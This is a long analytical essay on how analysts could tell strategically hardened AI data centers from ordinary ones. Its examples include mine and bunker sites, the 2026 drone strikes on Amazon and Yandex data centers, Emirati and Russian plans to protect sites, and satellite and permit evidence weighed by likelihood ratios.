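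Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on Norway's west coast, occupies a former olivine mine beside a deep fjord. It has advertised about 120,000 square meters of potential floor space, cold seawater for cooling, cheap renewable electricity and the security of being inside a mountain. Its customers have included the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, and it houses a Norwegian national supercomputer for research. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof turned a Cold War civil-defense bunker into a data center called Pionen, with artificial waterfalls and backup generators driven by engines designed for submarines. Bahnhof has used the bunker's atmosphere to promote its business. An intelligence report that listed only the blast doors, granite and submarine engines would be accurate, but it would mislead readers by omitting the commercial reasons for these choices.

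Tencent's site in Guizhou, in southwestern China, is harder to explain as a way to save money. The company, which owns the messaging service WeChat, cut new tunnels into a hillside instead of reusing a mine. It planned more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels and about 300,000 servers across the whole site, which it promoted as highly concealed, highly protected and energy-efficient. Guizhou's mild climate and plentiful hydroelectric power have drawn many data centers there, but a data center does not need a tunnel to benefit from either. American analysts might also recall that China moved arms factories into the same mountainous interior in the 1960s because it feared war.

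The timing suggests a more ordinary purpose. Tencent began trial operations at the site in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and described it as a store for its most important data. A company with around a billion users has good reason to want a very safe copy of its records. Even so, "protected" in the brochure may well mean protected against bombs. That would show that Tencent hardened a storage site, but not whether anyone has put a leading AI project inside.

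These sites also qualify the argument that burial is too slow and expensive to be worth trying. Hendrycks and colleagues made their estimates for the world's largest supercomputer, and they acknowledge that smaller underground installations are much easier to cool. A company that moves into an existing mine avoids most of the digging, but it has to fit into the space the miners left and find enough power and cooling. Lefdal has advertised room for more than 200 megawatts, which would be huge for a mine but is about a third of what Epoch AI estimates for Fairwater Atlanta. An old mine could therefore shelter a useful number of AI chips, or a vault of checkpoints, but it couldn't hold one of the largest training sites.

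### Guarding the weights

AI developers have a further reason to tighten security. The weights of a trained model are files, and anyone who copies them gets the product of an enormously expensive training run without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, sets out five security levels. Each describes the most capable attacker that a developer should be able to keep out:

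1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
4. The routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
5. The highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

State attackers first appear at level 4 of RAND's security scale, so a developer that aims for level 4 or 5 is openly preparing to stop a rival government from stealing its model weights. Preventing theft is a different problem from surviving an attack. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. A developer worried about destruction would, at least for storage, want more copies in more places and more people able to restart the work.

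Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights, but they don't stop someone from erasing the files or cutting off the cooling. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun restricting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding its weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits per second, copying them all would take about 18 days, which gives the company time to notice.

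| Measure | Hinders copying | Hinders destruction or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Encrypted weights | Yes | No |
| Shielding against electronic eavesdropping | Yes | No |
| Fewer copies of the weights | Yes | No, makes it easier |
| Vetting staff and restricting access | Yes | Yes, if the attacker needs an insider |
| Isolating the training network | Yes | Yes, against hackers |
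| Distant copies of checkpoints | No, adds a target | Yes |
| Spare power and cooling | No | Yes |
| Reinforced roof | No | Yes |

The two rows with a "yes" in both columns are the difficult cases. An insider who cannot reach the weights cannot steal or tamper with them, and a hacker shut out of the training network cannot quietly spoil the run. Good weight security therefore blocks espionage and covert sabotage, the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, but leaves the upper rungs open. A company that was only trying to protect its property might make a rival feel pushed toward violence. Hendrycks and colleagues would like companies to keep out only terrorists, but this is hard to do because a vetting program that stops a terrorist's accomplice will also stop some of a superpower's accomplices.

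Government policy also gives companies a reason to harden their data centers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that could do military and intelligence work and resist the most capable state attackers. A commercial company that wants this business will have to build what the government asks for.

### Data centers on Army land

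The US Army is already making such requests. In March 2026 it chose two companies for exclusive negotiations over data centers on its bases, according to *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-center company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The announcement calls the projects commercial and says the companies will pay for them. It also quotes the Secretary of the Army calling AI "a strategic asset". Neither lease was final in late November, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station.

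That month the Army invited proposals for nine more bases, and some of its terms would draw a foreign analyst's attention. J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that the Army's first preference is for "hardened, physically isolated campuses" fit for Top Secret work. The developer's power plant would have to restore electricity within one hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days, whereas a commercial site typically stores enough diesel for one or two days.

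The details look less like strategic protection. The 14 days of electricity are for the base, which the Army wants to keep running through a blackout, and the terms as reported do not promise the same to the data center. Power is the one thing the Army insists on, so it will consider a power plant alone but will reject a data center without one. The term "hardened" is tied to ICD 705, a standard that American intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their secrets. The standard deals mainly with break-ins and eavesdropping, so it belongs largely in the copying column of the table above. The Army's second preference is an ordinary large AI data center with an efficiency target. The developer must also return the land to its previous condition before the lease expires, which would be an odd requirement for a fortified site.

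A base offers developers a lot of land under a single owner. Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway would run for 50 years and those at the nine newer bases for 25, with a possible extension. The Army can take its rent in services instead of cash, which spares the developer a large early payment. A base also has a perimeter and armed personnel nearby, but a developer who wanted only a fenced site could get one elsewhere far more easily.

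The financial news item *以土地换算力* (华尔街见闻, 2026) gives Chinese readers a reasonably accurate account of the plan. It describes campuses that would combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site energy, lists Air Force bases that are also seeking developers, and puts the first two projects at about $2 billion each. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for the first Fairwater building in Wisconsin, $2 billion would buy about 53 megawatts of AI computing. If the figure excludes chips, it might buy 100, since Holbrook and colleagues say that a data center with its own power plant commonly costs over $20 million per megawatt. Either is small compared with the largest commercial campuses. A rival watching for an attempt to build superintelligence would learn more from Wisconsin or Abilene than from Fort Bliss, unless the Army projects grow a great deal.

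### Unnamed tenants

The same Chinese item names Blackstone as a part-owner of CyrusOne, while the Army names BlackRock, a different investment firm. The item made this small mistake even though the deal had a press release. Outsiders have much less information about many data centers. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports in *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* that the names of the technology companies behind on-site power plants are "largely obscure" in the available documents.

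Companies can have commercial reasons to hide their involvement in a data center. If a land buyer reveals that it is Google or Meta, it can expect neighboring land to become more expensive, and a named company is an easier target for local protest. Some sites also have no tenant to name. Thomas notes that the 4.5-gigawatt Homer City project in Pennsylvania has no announced main customer, and that generators have been ordered for a Utah campus that has no signed customer. When a multi-billion-dollar site has no named customer, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the customer is secret or does not exist.

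Even knowing who owns a data center may not identify the developer using it. According to Axios, xAI sells computing from Colossus 1 to Anthropic and from Colossus 2 to Google, although all three companies develop competing AI models. A rival that wanted to stop one developer's project could hit a building owned by another. Because the tenant can change without any construction, a correct identification can also go out of date.

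### One site for customers and a ministry

The Army projects show that some sites are both commercial and strategic. In return for each of the first two leases, the Army will receive a dedicated share of the computing for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). The rest would be available to paying customers. The developer has a commercial reason to build each site, the Army has a military reason to want it, and both will rely on the same power plant.

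It makes more sense to classify each measure separately than to classify the whole site. One campus might have a gas plant because connecting to the grid was slow, shielded rooms because the Army handles classified information, and a second cooling system because a bank required it. None of these would be strategic hardening. Reinforcing the roof so that AI work could continue through a missile attack would be strategic hardening, even if the roof also protected the bank's payment systems and the bank covered part of the cost.

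Military use does not establish whether a site is hardened, since the armed forces buy plenty of ordinary buildings. A rival could correctly describe the Fort Bliss campus as partly military, but would still need to find out whether it was built to survive an attack.

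## Attacks on data centers in 2026 and the protection that followed

Two states attacked large commercial data centers with drones in 2026. Iran damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, and Ukraine hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes, and Ukraine for Russian strikes on its own data centers. Neither was trying to stop a dangerous AI project, but the attacks are still good evidence of how well commercial resilience protects a site against a state, because Amazon and Yandex both spend heavily on staying online. Backups saved most of the customers' data, but the sites themselves had very little protection.

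### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The attacks began on March 1. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes a status message in which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that objects had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power, including its generators, while it put out the fire, so more generators would not have helped.

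AWS gave a fuller account on March 3 in status messages copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and another had hit close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and in some places water used to fight fires added to the damage. Two of the three availability zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third was working, though some of its services were impaired because they depended on the other two.

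AWS places its zones far enough apart that one flood or tornado should not reach two of them, but Iran could target two deliberately. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that losing two zones at once broke the standard recovery plans, in which the surviving zones take over. If every customer in the UAE had paid to run in two zones, and customers were split evenly among the three possible pairs, a third of them would have been using the two zones that Iran hit.

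The incident in Bahrain looked less serious at first. AWS described it as a "localized power issue" for about 17 hours before mentioning a drone. It expected repairs to take at least a day, but they took far longer. MongoDB, a database company whose service runs on AWS, told its customers that their systems in Bahrain could not run, be moved to another region or be restored from backups. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows the problem continuing on September 3.

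Later that month AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, or only in Bahrain. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what it had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. A customer could have spread its data across the Bahrain zones, as AWS's designs encourage, and still have lost it. AWS was still trying to recover resources in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been working on March 3.

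Customers with copies of their data outside the Gulf did much better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes AWS as saying that most customers had re-established operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Iran was not attacking data centers in Europe or the United States, so a copy there was safe and much more useful than a second site in the same small country.

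### Yandex's sites in Russia

Yandex had put more distance between its data centers, but this gave little protection. Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers in four days: Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8; Kaluga, more than 200 miles to the west, on October 9; and a site near Vladimir, east of Moscow, on October 11. Sasovo and Vladimir went completely offline and Kaluga lost part of its equipment, as Benson reports in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026).

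The explainer *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*, from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, cites a BBC report that Yandex regularly held drills in which it shut down one data center and moved the load to the other five. Yandex tried to do this after the first strike. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports that Yandex said it had moved its workloads and that the other sites were operating normally, although customers might have trouble creating new resources. Even then, a monitoring group saw connectivity on Yandex's network fall to about 70% of normal.

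After the third strike, Yandex's cloud platform went into emergency mode, which a Russian industry analyst took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. People across Russia could not call taxis, make payments or read their email, and some diabetics lost access to glucose-monitoring services.

A company might prepare to lose one data center but not three because the extra equipment is expensive. As a rough example, suppose six equal data centers carry a total load of 5 units. To survive the loss of any one, each needs a capacity of 1 unit, for a total of 6. With that capacity, losing two and a half sites leaves 3.5 units, enough for 70% of the load. To survive the loss of any three, the company needs a total capacity of 10 units, because the remaining three sites must carry the whole load. That is two-thirds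 more equipment, and half the total would normally sit idle. Few businesses would pay for this unless they expected an attack.

Meduza cites Yandex's user agreement as further evidence that the company had not planned for drones. On October 11 Yandex classed drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control and disclaimed liability for them. This is weaker evidence than the drills, since a lawyer might add such a clause whatever the engineers had planned. The location of Yandex's expansion is a better clue. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* announced a new availability zone for 2026 near an existing data center in the Vladimir region, so that data could travel between them in under a millisecond. The short delay is useful to a bank processing payments, but the proximity puts both data centers within easy reach of the same group of drones.

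Yandex restored most of its customers' data much faster than it could replace equipment. By November 10 it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The rest, which Meduza puts at roughly 100,000 terabytes, was lost because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months, according to an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

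### What happened to the AI computers

The struck data centers housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its AI models. All three escaped damage. By October 26, 18 days after the first strike, Yandex had moved them out and was installing them at new sites, but they were not yet back online. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) describes the new sites as more secure. Two of the supercomputers had been at Sasovo, which shut down on the day of the first strike, so the attack had probably stopped those two for more than two weeks.

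A state using sabotage to hold back a rival's AI project would want that kind of delay. Yandex could move its machines by truck, but Microsoft would have trouble finding another site with enough spare power for the first Fairwater building, let alone moving everything there.

In the Gulf and in Russia, good backups preserved customers' data even where the buildings burned. A checkpoint stored at a distant site would probably preserve a model in the same way, but the developer could not finish training until it found more chips.

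Whether a state could do the same to another data center depends partly on distance. The Gulf is within range of Iranian drones, and western Russia is within range of Ukrainian ones, but Wisconsin is thousands of miles from any state that might want to bomb it. That distance protects Microsoft's data center there, but Microsoft didn't create it, and the generators outside are not a substitute for it. Analysts who counted generators as protection against a military attack should give them much less weight after 2026.

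### The Emirati campus

Companies can do little on their own against drones and missiles. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* points out that they have security staff but no air defenses, and that their data centers cannot move. Companies usually need a government's help, and the UAE's government has a large AI project to protect.

The Emirati AI company G42 and American partners are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed a site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

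The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the UAE government is reconsidering the data center's design. Reuters spoke to six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. They did not all describe the same changes, and some changes sounded more settled than others.

| Feature of the project | Sources for it | Status in September 2026 |
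|---|---|---|
| First phase in Abu Dhabi | Public; two sources expect it to continue | Under construction |
| Changes to protect the first phase from the air | Two | Expected |
| Later phases at several sites around the country | Four | Likely |
| Some facilities underground | Four | Under consideration |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Two | Under consideration |
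| Drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming | Three | Going into the redesign |
| Blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and extra cooling | One | Likely |

Only the first row describes something the developer has publicly committed to building. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a new master plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" against the standards expected of such important infrastructure. This is consistent with what the sources said, because the first phase could be going ahead on schedule while officials redraw the rest.

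The reports of dispersal are worth taking seriously because four sources describe it, and some of them had been briefed on the discussions. Only one person described the concrete and extra backup. Interceptors would be the clearest sign of hardening, since bank and cloud customers don't expect a data center to have missile defenses. Extra backup power and cooling would be the least clear sign, because a campus with only those would look like any data center with demanding customers, even if G42 had added them out of fear of Iran.

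Dispersal could also make AI training easier to disrupt, since a job that needed every site would stop if an attacker hit any one of them. Spreading out makes more sense for serving users across the country. The chairman of Oracle, one of the partners, has said the first phase alone could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to leading AI models.

### Russia's move underground

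Russia has gone further in writing down what it wants. Its Ministry of Digital Development approved recommendations in October for protecting data centers from drones, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). An industry task force had sorted critical sites into three classes:

- K1: strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour.
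- K2: sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or an industry.
- K3: corporate data centers whose loss would mainly hurt the company that owns them.

The ministry wants existing data centers to be harder to see from the air and surrounded by layers of defenses. It wants strategic sites still under construction to be built underground or in bunkers. The protective structures should keep cooling and power running along with the computers, which makes sense after the fires and power cuts in the Gulf. A new coordination center would connect operators with the emergency services and the military.

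These measures are recommendations, and operators have yet to build most of them. Some have started putting up anti-drone nets. Carrying out all the measures could raise customers' prices by as much as 10%. Operators have reason to hurry because the attacks continued after the Yandex strikes. Ukrainian drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region, and later hit data centers belonging to the tax service.

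The classes have little to do with AI. A site that runs tax collection could be K1 because an hour's outage would disrupt the government, while a site that trains a powerful model might be only K3 because nobody but its operator would notice if training stopped for a day. A foreign analyst who assumed that Russia's best-protected data centers held its most advanced AI could easily mistake a tax-collection site for an AI site.

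Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, is also planning underground data centers, according to a newspaper report based on company sources and relayed in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Another source said that Rostelecom was discussing a joint site with the mining company Nornickel, which knows how to build underground and keep people safe there. Experts thought such sites could give government and corporate customers a safer place for backups. Sources expected the sites to protect against drones and some missiles.

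The source at Rostelecom described three levels of protection: the company would first keep copies of its data at a backup site, then spread its computing over several distant sites, and finally go underground. A company worried about floods might well take the first two steps. Rostelecom would reportedly go underground for protection from attack, whereas the older commercial sites moved into mines for cheap space and cool water.

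Yandex is spreading its cloud over new, independent sites around Russia and now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* describes the sites as "secret availability zones". Yandex has just lost two data centers to drones, so it has an obvious reason not to publish the new addresses, and its secrecy need not suggest a forbidden project.

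### Protection from one enemy, seen by another

An analyst who called these new Russian or Emirati sites hardened would often be right. If G42 installs interceptors so that its AI campus can survive Iranian missiles, that is strategic hardening. A bunker for Russian tax records is hardened too, though it does not protect an AI project. But a third state worried about advanced AI would be wrong to conclude that the protection was meant to counter threats from that state.

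Similar construction in Russia is easier to dismiss as evidence of a bid for AI dominance, because Ukraine's drones are enough to explain it and Russia is poorly placed to compete. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by a Kremlin-aligned university that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The university has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap, except perhaps to win more funding. Russia has lost many engineers since 2022 and cannot easily buy advanced chips. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, an old model that Russia would struggle to replace and that is too slow to compete for AI dominance, however well protected.

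The Emirati campus could worry a rival much more. Its 5 gigawatts would be more than twice the capacity Epoch AI expects at Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028. OpenAI is involved, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. G42's controlling owner is also the UAE's national security adviser. A Chinese official could reasonably see the campus as part of the American AI effort, and could also notice that parts of it were being put underground.

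The threat from Iran is still the best explanation for the protection. Iran has already hit data centers in the UAE and threatened this campus by name, and in October its security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors, so the timing doesn't require a second motive. One is still possible, because a government that wanted to protect an AI project from China could truthfully say it was worried about Iran.

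A third state might also care less about why the defenses were built than about whether its own sabotage would still work. Suppose it thinks hackers have a 60% chance of stopping the campus and missiles have a 90% chance. If interceptors and concrete cut the missiles' chance to 40%, the state's best chance falls from 90% to 60%, even though the builders were thinking only of Iran. But a state that would never fire missiles at a site beside an American air base was already relying on hackers, so its best chance is still 60%. Jammers and concrete don't stop a hacker or a bribed technician, so the Emirati measures leave most of the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder intact.

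A data center can also outlast the threat it was designed to withstand. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burial takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction. If so, an underground site that the UAE begins in 2027 might not open until the mid-2030s, when the war with Iran may be long over. Foreign analysts would then see a buried AI data center with air defenses and no active enemy nearby, and they would need to remember why it was designed that way.

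Governments can also protect data centers by deterring attacks rather than building defenses. In response to Iran's strikes on Amazon, CSIS's article proposes that the United States declare it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, while leaving vague which companies it means. But the same policy would apply to a state that bombed an American data center because it feared superintelligence, and that state might see the policy as protecting the projects it wanted to be able to stop.

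## What a rival can observe and which features are informative

Large data centers are difficult to hide because they cover a lot of land and take a long time to build. Brookings calls them costly to conceal. A foreign analyst can usually find out that a site exists, roughly how big it is and what equipment stands outside, but finding out why the owner bought that equipment is much harder.

Even a small research group can afford commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel or finer, an analyst can usually recognize the main outdoor equipment. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images are much coarser, but they are frequent enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Epoch AI also uses thermal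 images from drones to help determine when a building has started operating. A foreign government would struggle to fly drones over data centers in the United States, but the major powers have their own spy satellites.

Documents often reveal more than pictures. American developers typically need building, water and air-quality permits, and many local governments put these online. Air permits are especially useful because they list the number and power of a site's backup generators, whose diesel engines pollute. Power contracts and grid operators' announcements of new customers indicate how much electricity a site expects to use. Equipment orders can reveal a planned power plant before construction starts. Companies also publish details and occasionally their reasons, as Microsoft did when it explained why the AI chips in Atlanta have no backup generators.

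Spies can look for unpublished material such as design drawings, budgets and customer contracts. Brookings notes that intelligence services have targeted foreign telecommunications and data infrastructure for decades. An internal memo in which engineers justify extra generators by counting past grid failures might be the most useful thing to steal. A company that tightens security to protect its model weights may well keep spies away from that memo too.

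### What Epoch AI can work out

Epoch AI's published method shows what outsiders can learn about data centers without espionage. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Backup generators are so common at data centers that they help identify them, so an analyst who treated generators as a sign of hardening would suspect most of the sites in Epoch AI's database.

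The next step is to estimate how much electricity the computers use. All that electricity becomes heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure:

computing power = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

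Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the electrical power used for computing by the power needed per chip. If a chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and Epoch AI multiplies that by its usual factor of 1.74 to cover the surrounding equipment, each chip accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts. The 636 megawatts at Fairwater Atlanta would then run about 305,000 chips. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

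These estimates are good but not precise. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Atlanta would mean between about 450 and 890 megawatts. Estimates are better when they draw on several sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

Some sites are much harder to assess. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. A rival that relied on this database could miss about half of that capacity, though a national intelligence service presumably has a longer list.

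Epoch AI is much less certain about who uses a site. It lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of Fairwater Atlanta and does not know whether Microsoft will occupy two more buildings under construction on the campus. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, even though Google owns the chips.

A rival will find it even harder to tell what the computers are doing, because the same chips in the same building can both train a new model and answer customers' questions. In Inner Mongolia, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is building a data center that will have at least 160,000 Huawei chips. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek plans to use the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them (TechNode, 2026). A photograph of the finished building would not show which use DeepSeek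 had chosen, and DeepSeek could change its plans without altering the building.

An analyst can use Epoch AI's evidence to look for protection, although Epoch AI's method does not measure it either. Suppose a permit for a site as large as Fairwater Atlanta listed 100 generators of 3 megawatts each. The site would need about 763 megawatts, including Epoch AI's usual 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads at a large cloud company, and the generators would cover 39% of that. They could protect the storage and networking but could not keep all the AI chips running. According to Epoch AI, backup capacity well below peak demand is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. In such cases, comparing the generators' capacity with peak demand makes the site seem less prepared for a siege than the number of generators alone would suggest.

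### The United States, China and the Gulf

The United States is the easiest of the three to study. Besides the permits, some sites have tax agreements on public record, and investors and local newspapers ask questions. But state and local laws vary, so some construction information is not public, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Company announcements can also mislead. The Federation of American Scientists found inconsistencies between announcements and satellite images at both xAI's first Memphis site and a data center in Ajman, in the UAE.

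China publishes less, but a foreign analyst can still learn a lot about its data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. A satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Epoch AI used these traces, along with parked cars in one case, to judge which buildings were running. A local government announcement about a completion filing helped date another building. For one still under construction, Epoch AI reduced a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by about a quarter, because racks in the surrounding development zone were reportedly about 76% occupied. The adjustment is sensible but assumes that Huawei's building will be typical of the area. Epoch AI names Huawei as the owner of the chips but does not name a user.

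Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers another Inner Mongolian campus, names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible user. The evidence that the campus handles training comes from VNET, which runs it. Chinese local governments publicize some of their plans. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* traces whole data-center districts, including the substations, power stations and wind and solar farms that local governments and national power companies are building to support them. An analyst who saw only one campus might mistake a nearby power station that serves the whole district for that campus's private protection.

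Trade records can help show how much computing a country has without identifying the buildings that house it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2025. If so, a foreign government could know that China had a large amount of computing without knowing where it was, and might start looking for it in buildings whose purpose is unclear.

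In the Gulf, outsiders depend more on company announcements, satellite images and leaks, such as those about Stargate UAE's redesign. A foreign analyst can also misread features designed for the climate. American substations are usually open yards, while those in the UAE may be indoors to protect them from the heat, and some are indoors to reduce noise. An analyst used to American sites might think the roof over the transformers was built to protect them from drones.

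An American analyst studying China has fewer public documents for correcting a misread image than a Chinese analyst studying the United States. The Chinese analyst can read a Wisconsin air permit, for example, but the permit helps only if Beijing trusts it.

### Which kinds of protection look different

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied the same difficulty in arms control. In *Dual Use Deception*, they examined how easily an observer could distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They compared how the military and civilian versions look, how they are developed and produced, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version could become a military one. In the 1970s, for example, space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar technology, but civilian launch centers stood above ground and looked nothing like remote underground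 missile silos.

Cheap data-center protection is hard for a rival to identify. A generator looks the same whatever its purpose, and the same contractors install it under the same permits. An owner can start copying checkpoints to a distant site within days and without any construction. The heaviest fortification is fairly easy to identify if somebody is watching, because a large underground hall takes years to dig and looks different from ordinary construction for most of that time.

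Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI look alike and because inspectors who got close enough to tell them apart would see too many other secrets. They are concerned with what the software does, which is harder to observe than whether a building has a thick roof. But they also quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear plants, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection." A photograph of a data center usually can't show what goes on inside it either.

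### The likelihood ratio

A feature is informative if it is much more common at one kind of site than at the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = share of strategically hardened sites with the feature ÷ share of ordinary sites with the feature

Suppose 99% of hardened sites and 90% of ordinary ones have backup generators. The ratio is 1.1, so seeing generators should hardly change an analyst's view of whether a site is hardened. If 30% of hardened sites and 0.1% of ordinary ones have missile interceptors, the ratio is 300. How worried the analyst should be also depends on the base rate, which is the share of comparable sites that are hardened.

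The absence of a feature can also be informative. Suppose that 90% of hardened sites and 60% of ordinary ones have enough backup power for all their AI chips. Full backup is then only 1.5 times as likely at a hardened site as at an ordinary one. But 10% of hardened sites and 40% of ordinary ones lack full backup, so its absence is four times as likely at an ordinary site. On these invented figures, Microsoft's decision to do without generators for the AI chips in Atlanta is stronger evidence that the site is ordinary than full backup would have been that it was hardened.

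An analyst can also misjudge which hypothesis the evidence supports. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suspects that a Chinese military complex, probably a hardened command center, may also hide a data center for developing AGI. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert program would try to conceal it. That is true, but it does not make the missing evidence suspicious. A command center without a large data center would almost always lack the visible cooling equipment, while a secret data center would lack it only if the concealment worked. The absence of this equipment is therefore at most very weak evidence for a secret data center, and is probably evidence against one.

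The table rates some common features by how much more often they appear at hardened sites than at ordinary large AI sites in countries at peace. "Weak" means less than about twice as often, "moderate" means two to ten times as often, and "strong" means more than ten times as often. The ratings are judgments, because there is no public list of strategically hardened AI data centers from which to calculate the real ratios.

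| Feature | Commercial explanation | Strategic explanation | Visibility | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generators | Grid failures | Computing continues after an attack on the grid | High | Weak |
| Main power plant on site | Long wait for a grid connection | Independence from the grid | High | Weak |
| Fences, guards and vehicle barriers | Theft, terrorism and protests | Keeping saboteurs out | High | Weak |
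| Linked campuses far apart | Too little power or land in one place | Work continues after one campus is lost | High for the buildings, low for how they share work | Weak |
| Unnamed tenant | Land prices, protests, or no tenant yet | Hiding the project | High, since the gap is obvious | Weak |
| Very strict protection of model weights | Theft of an expensive product | Keeping out a rival's spies and hackers | Low | Weak |
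| Halls in an existing mine or bunker | Cheap space, cool water and publicity | Protection from bombs | Medium | Moderate |
| Supplies for weeks of isolation | Remote site or unreliable deliveries | Outlasting a long attack | Low | Moderate |
| Heavily reinforced roof | Severe storms or a hazardous neighbor | Protection from drones and missiles | Medium during construction, low afterward | Moderate |
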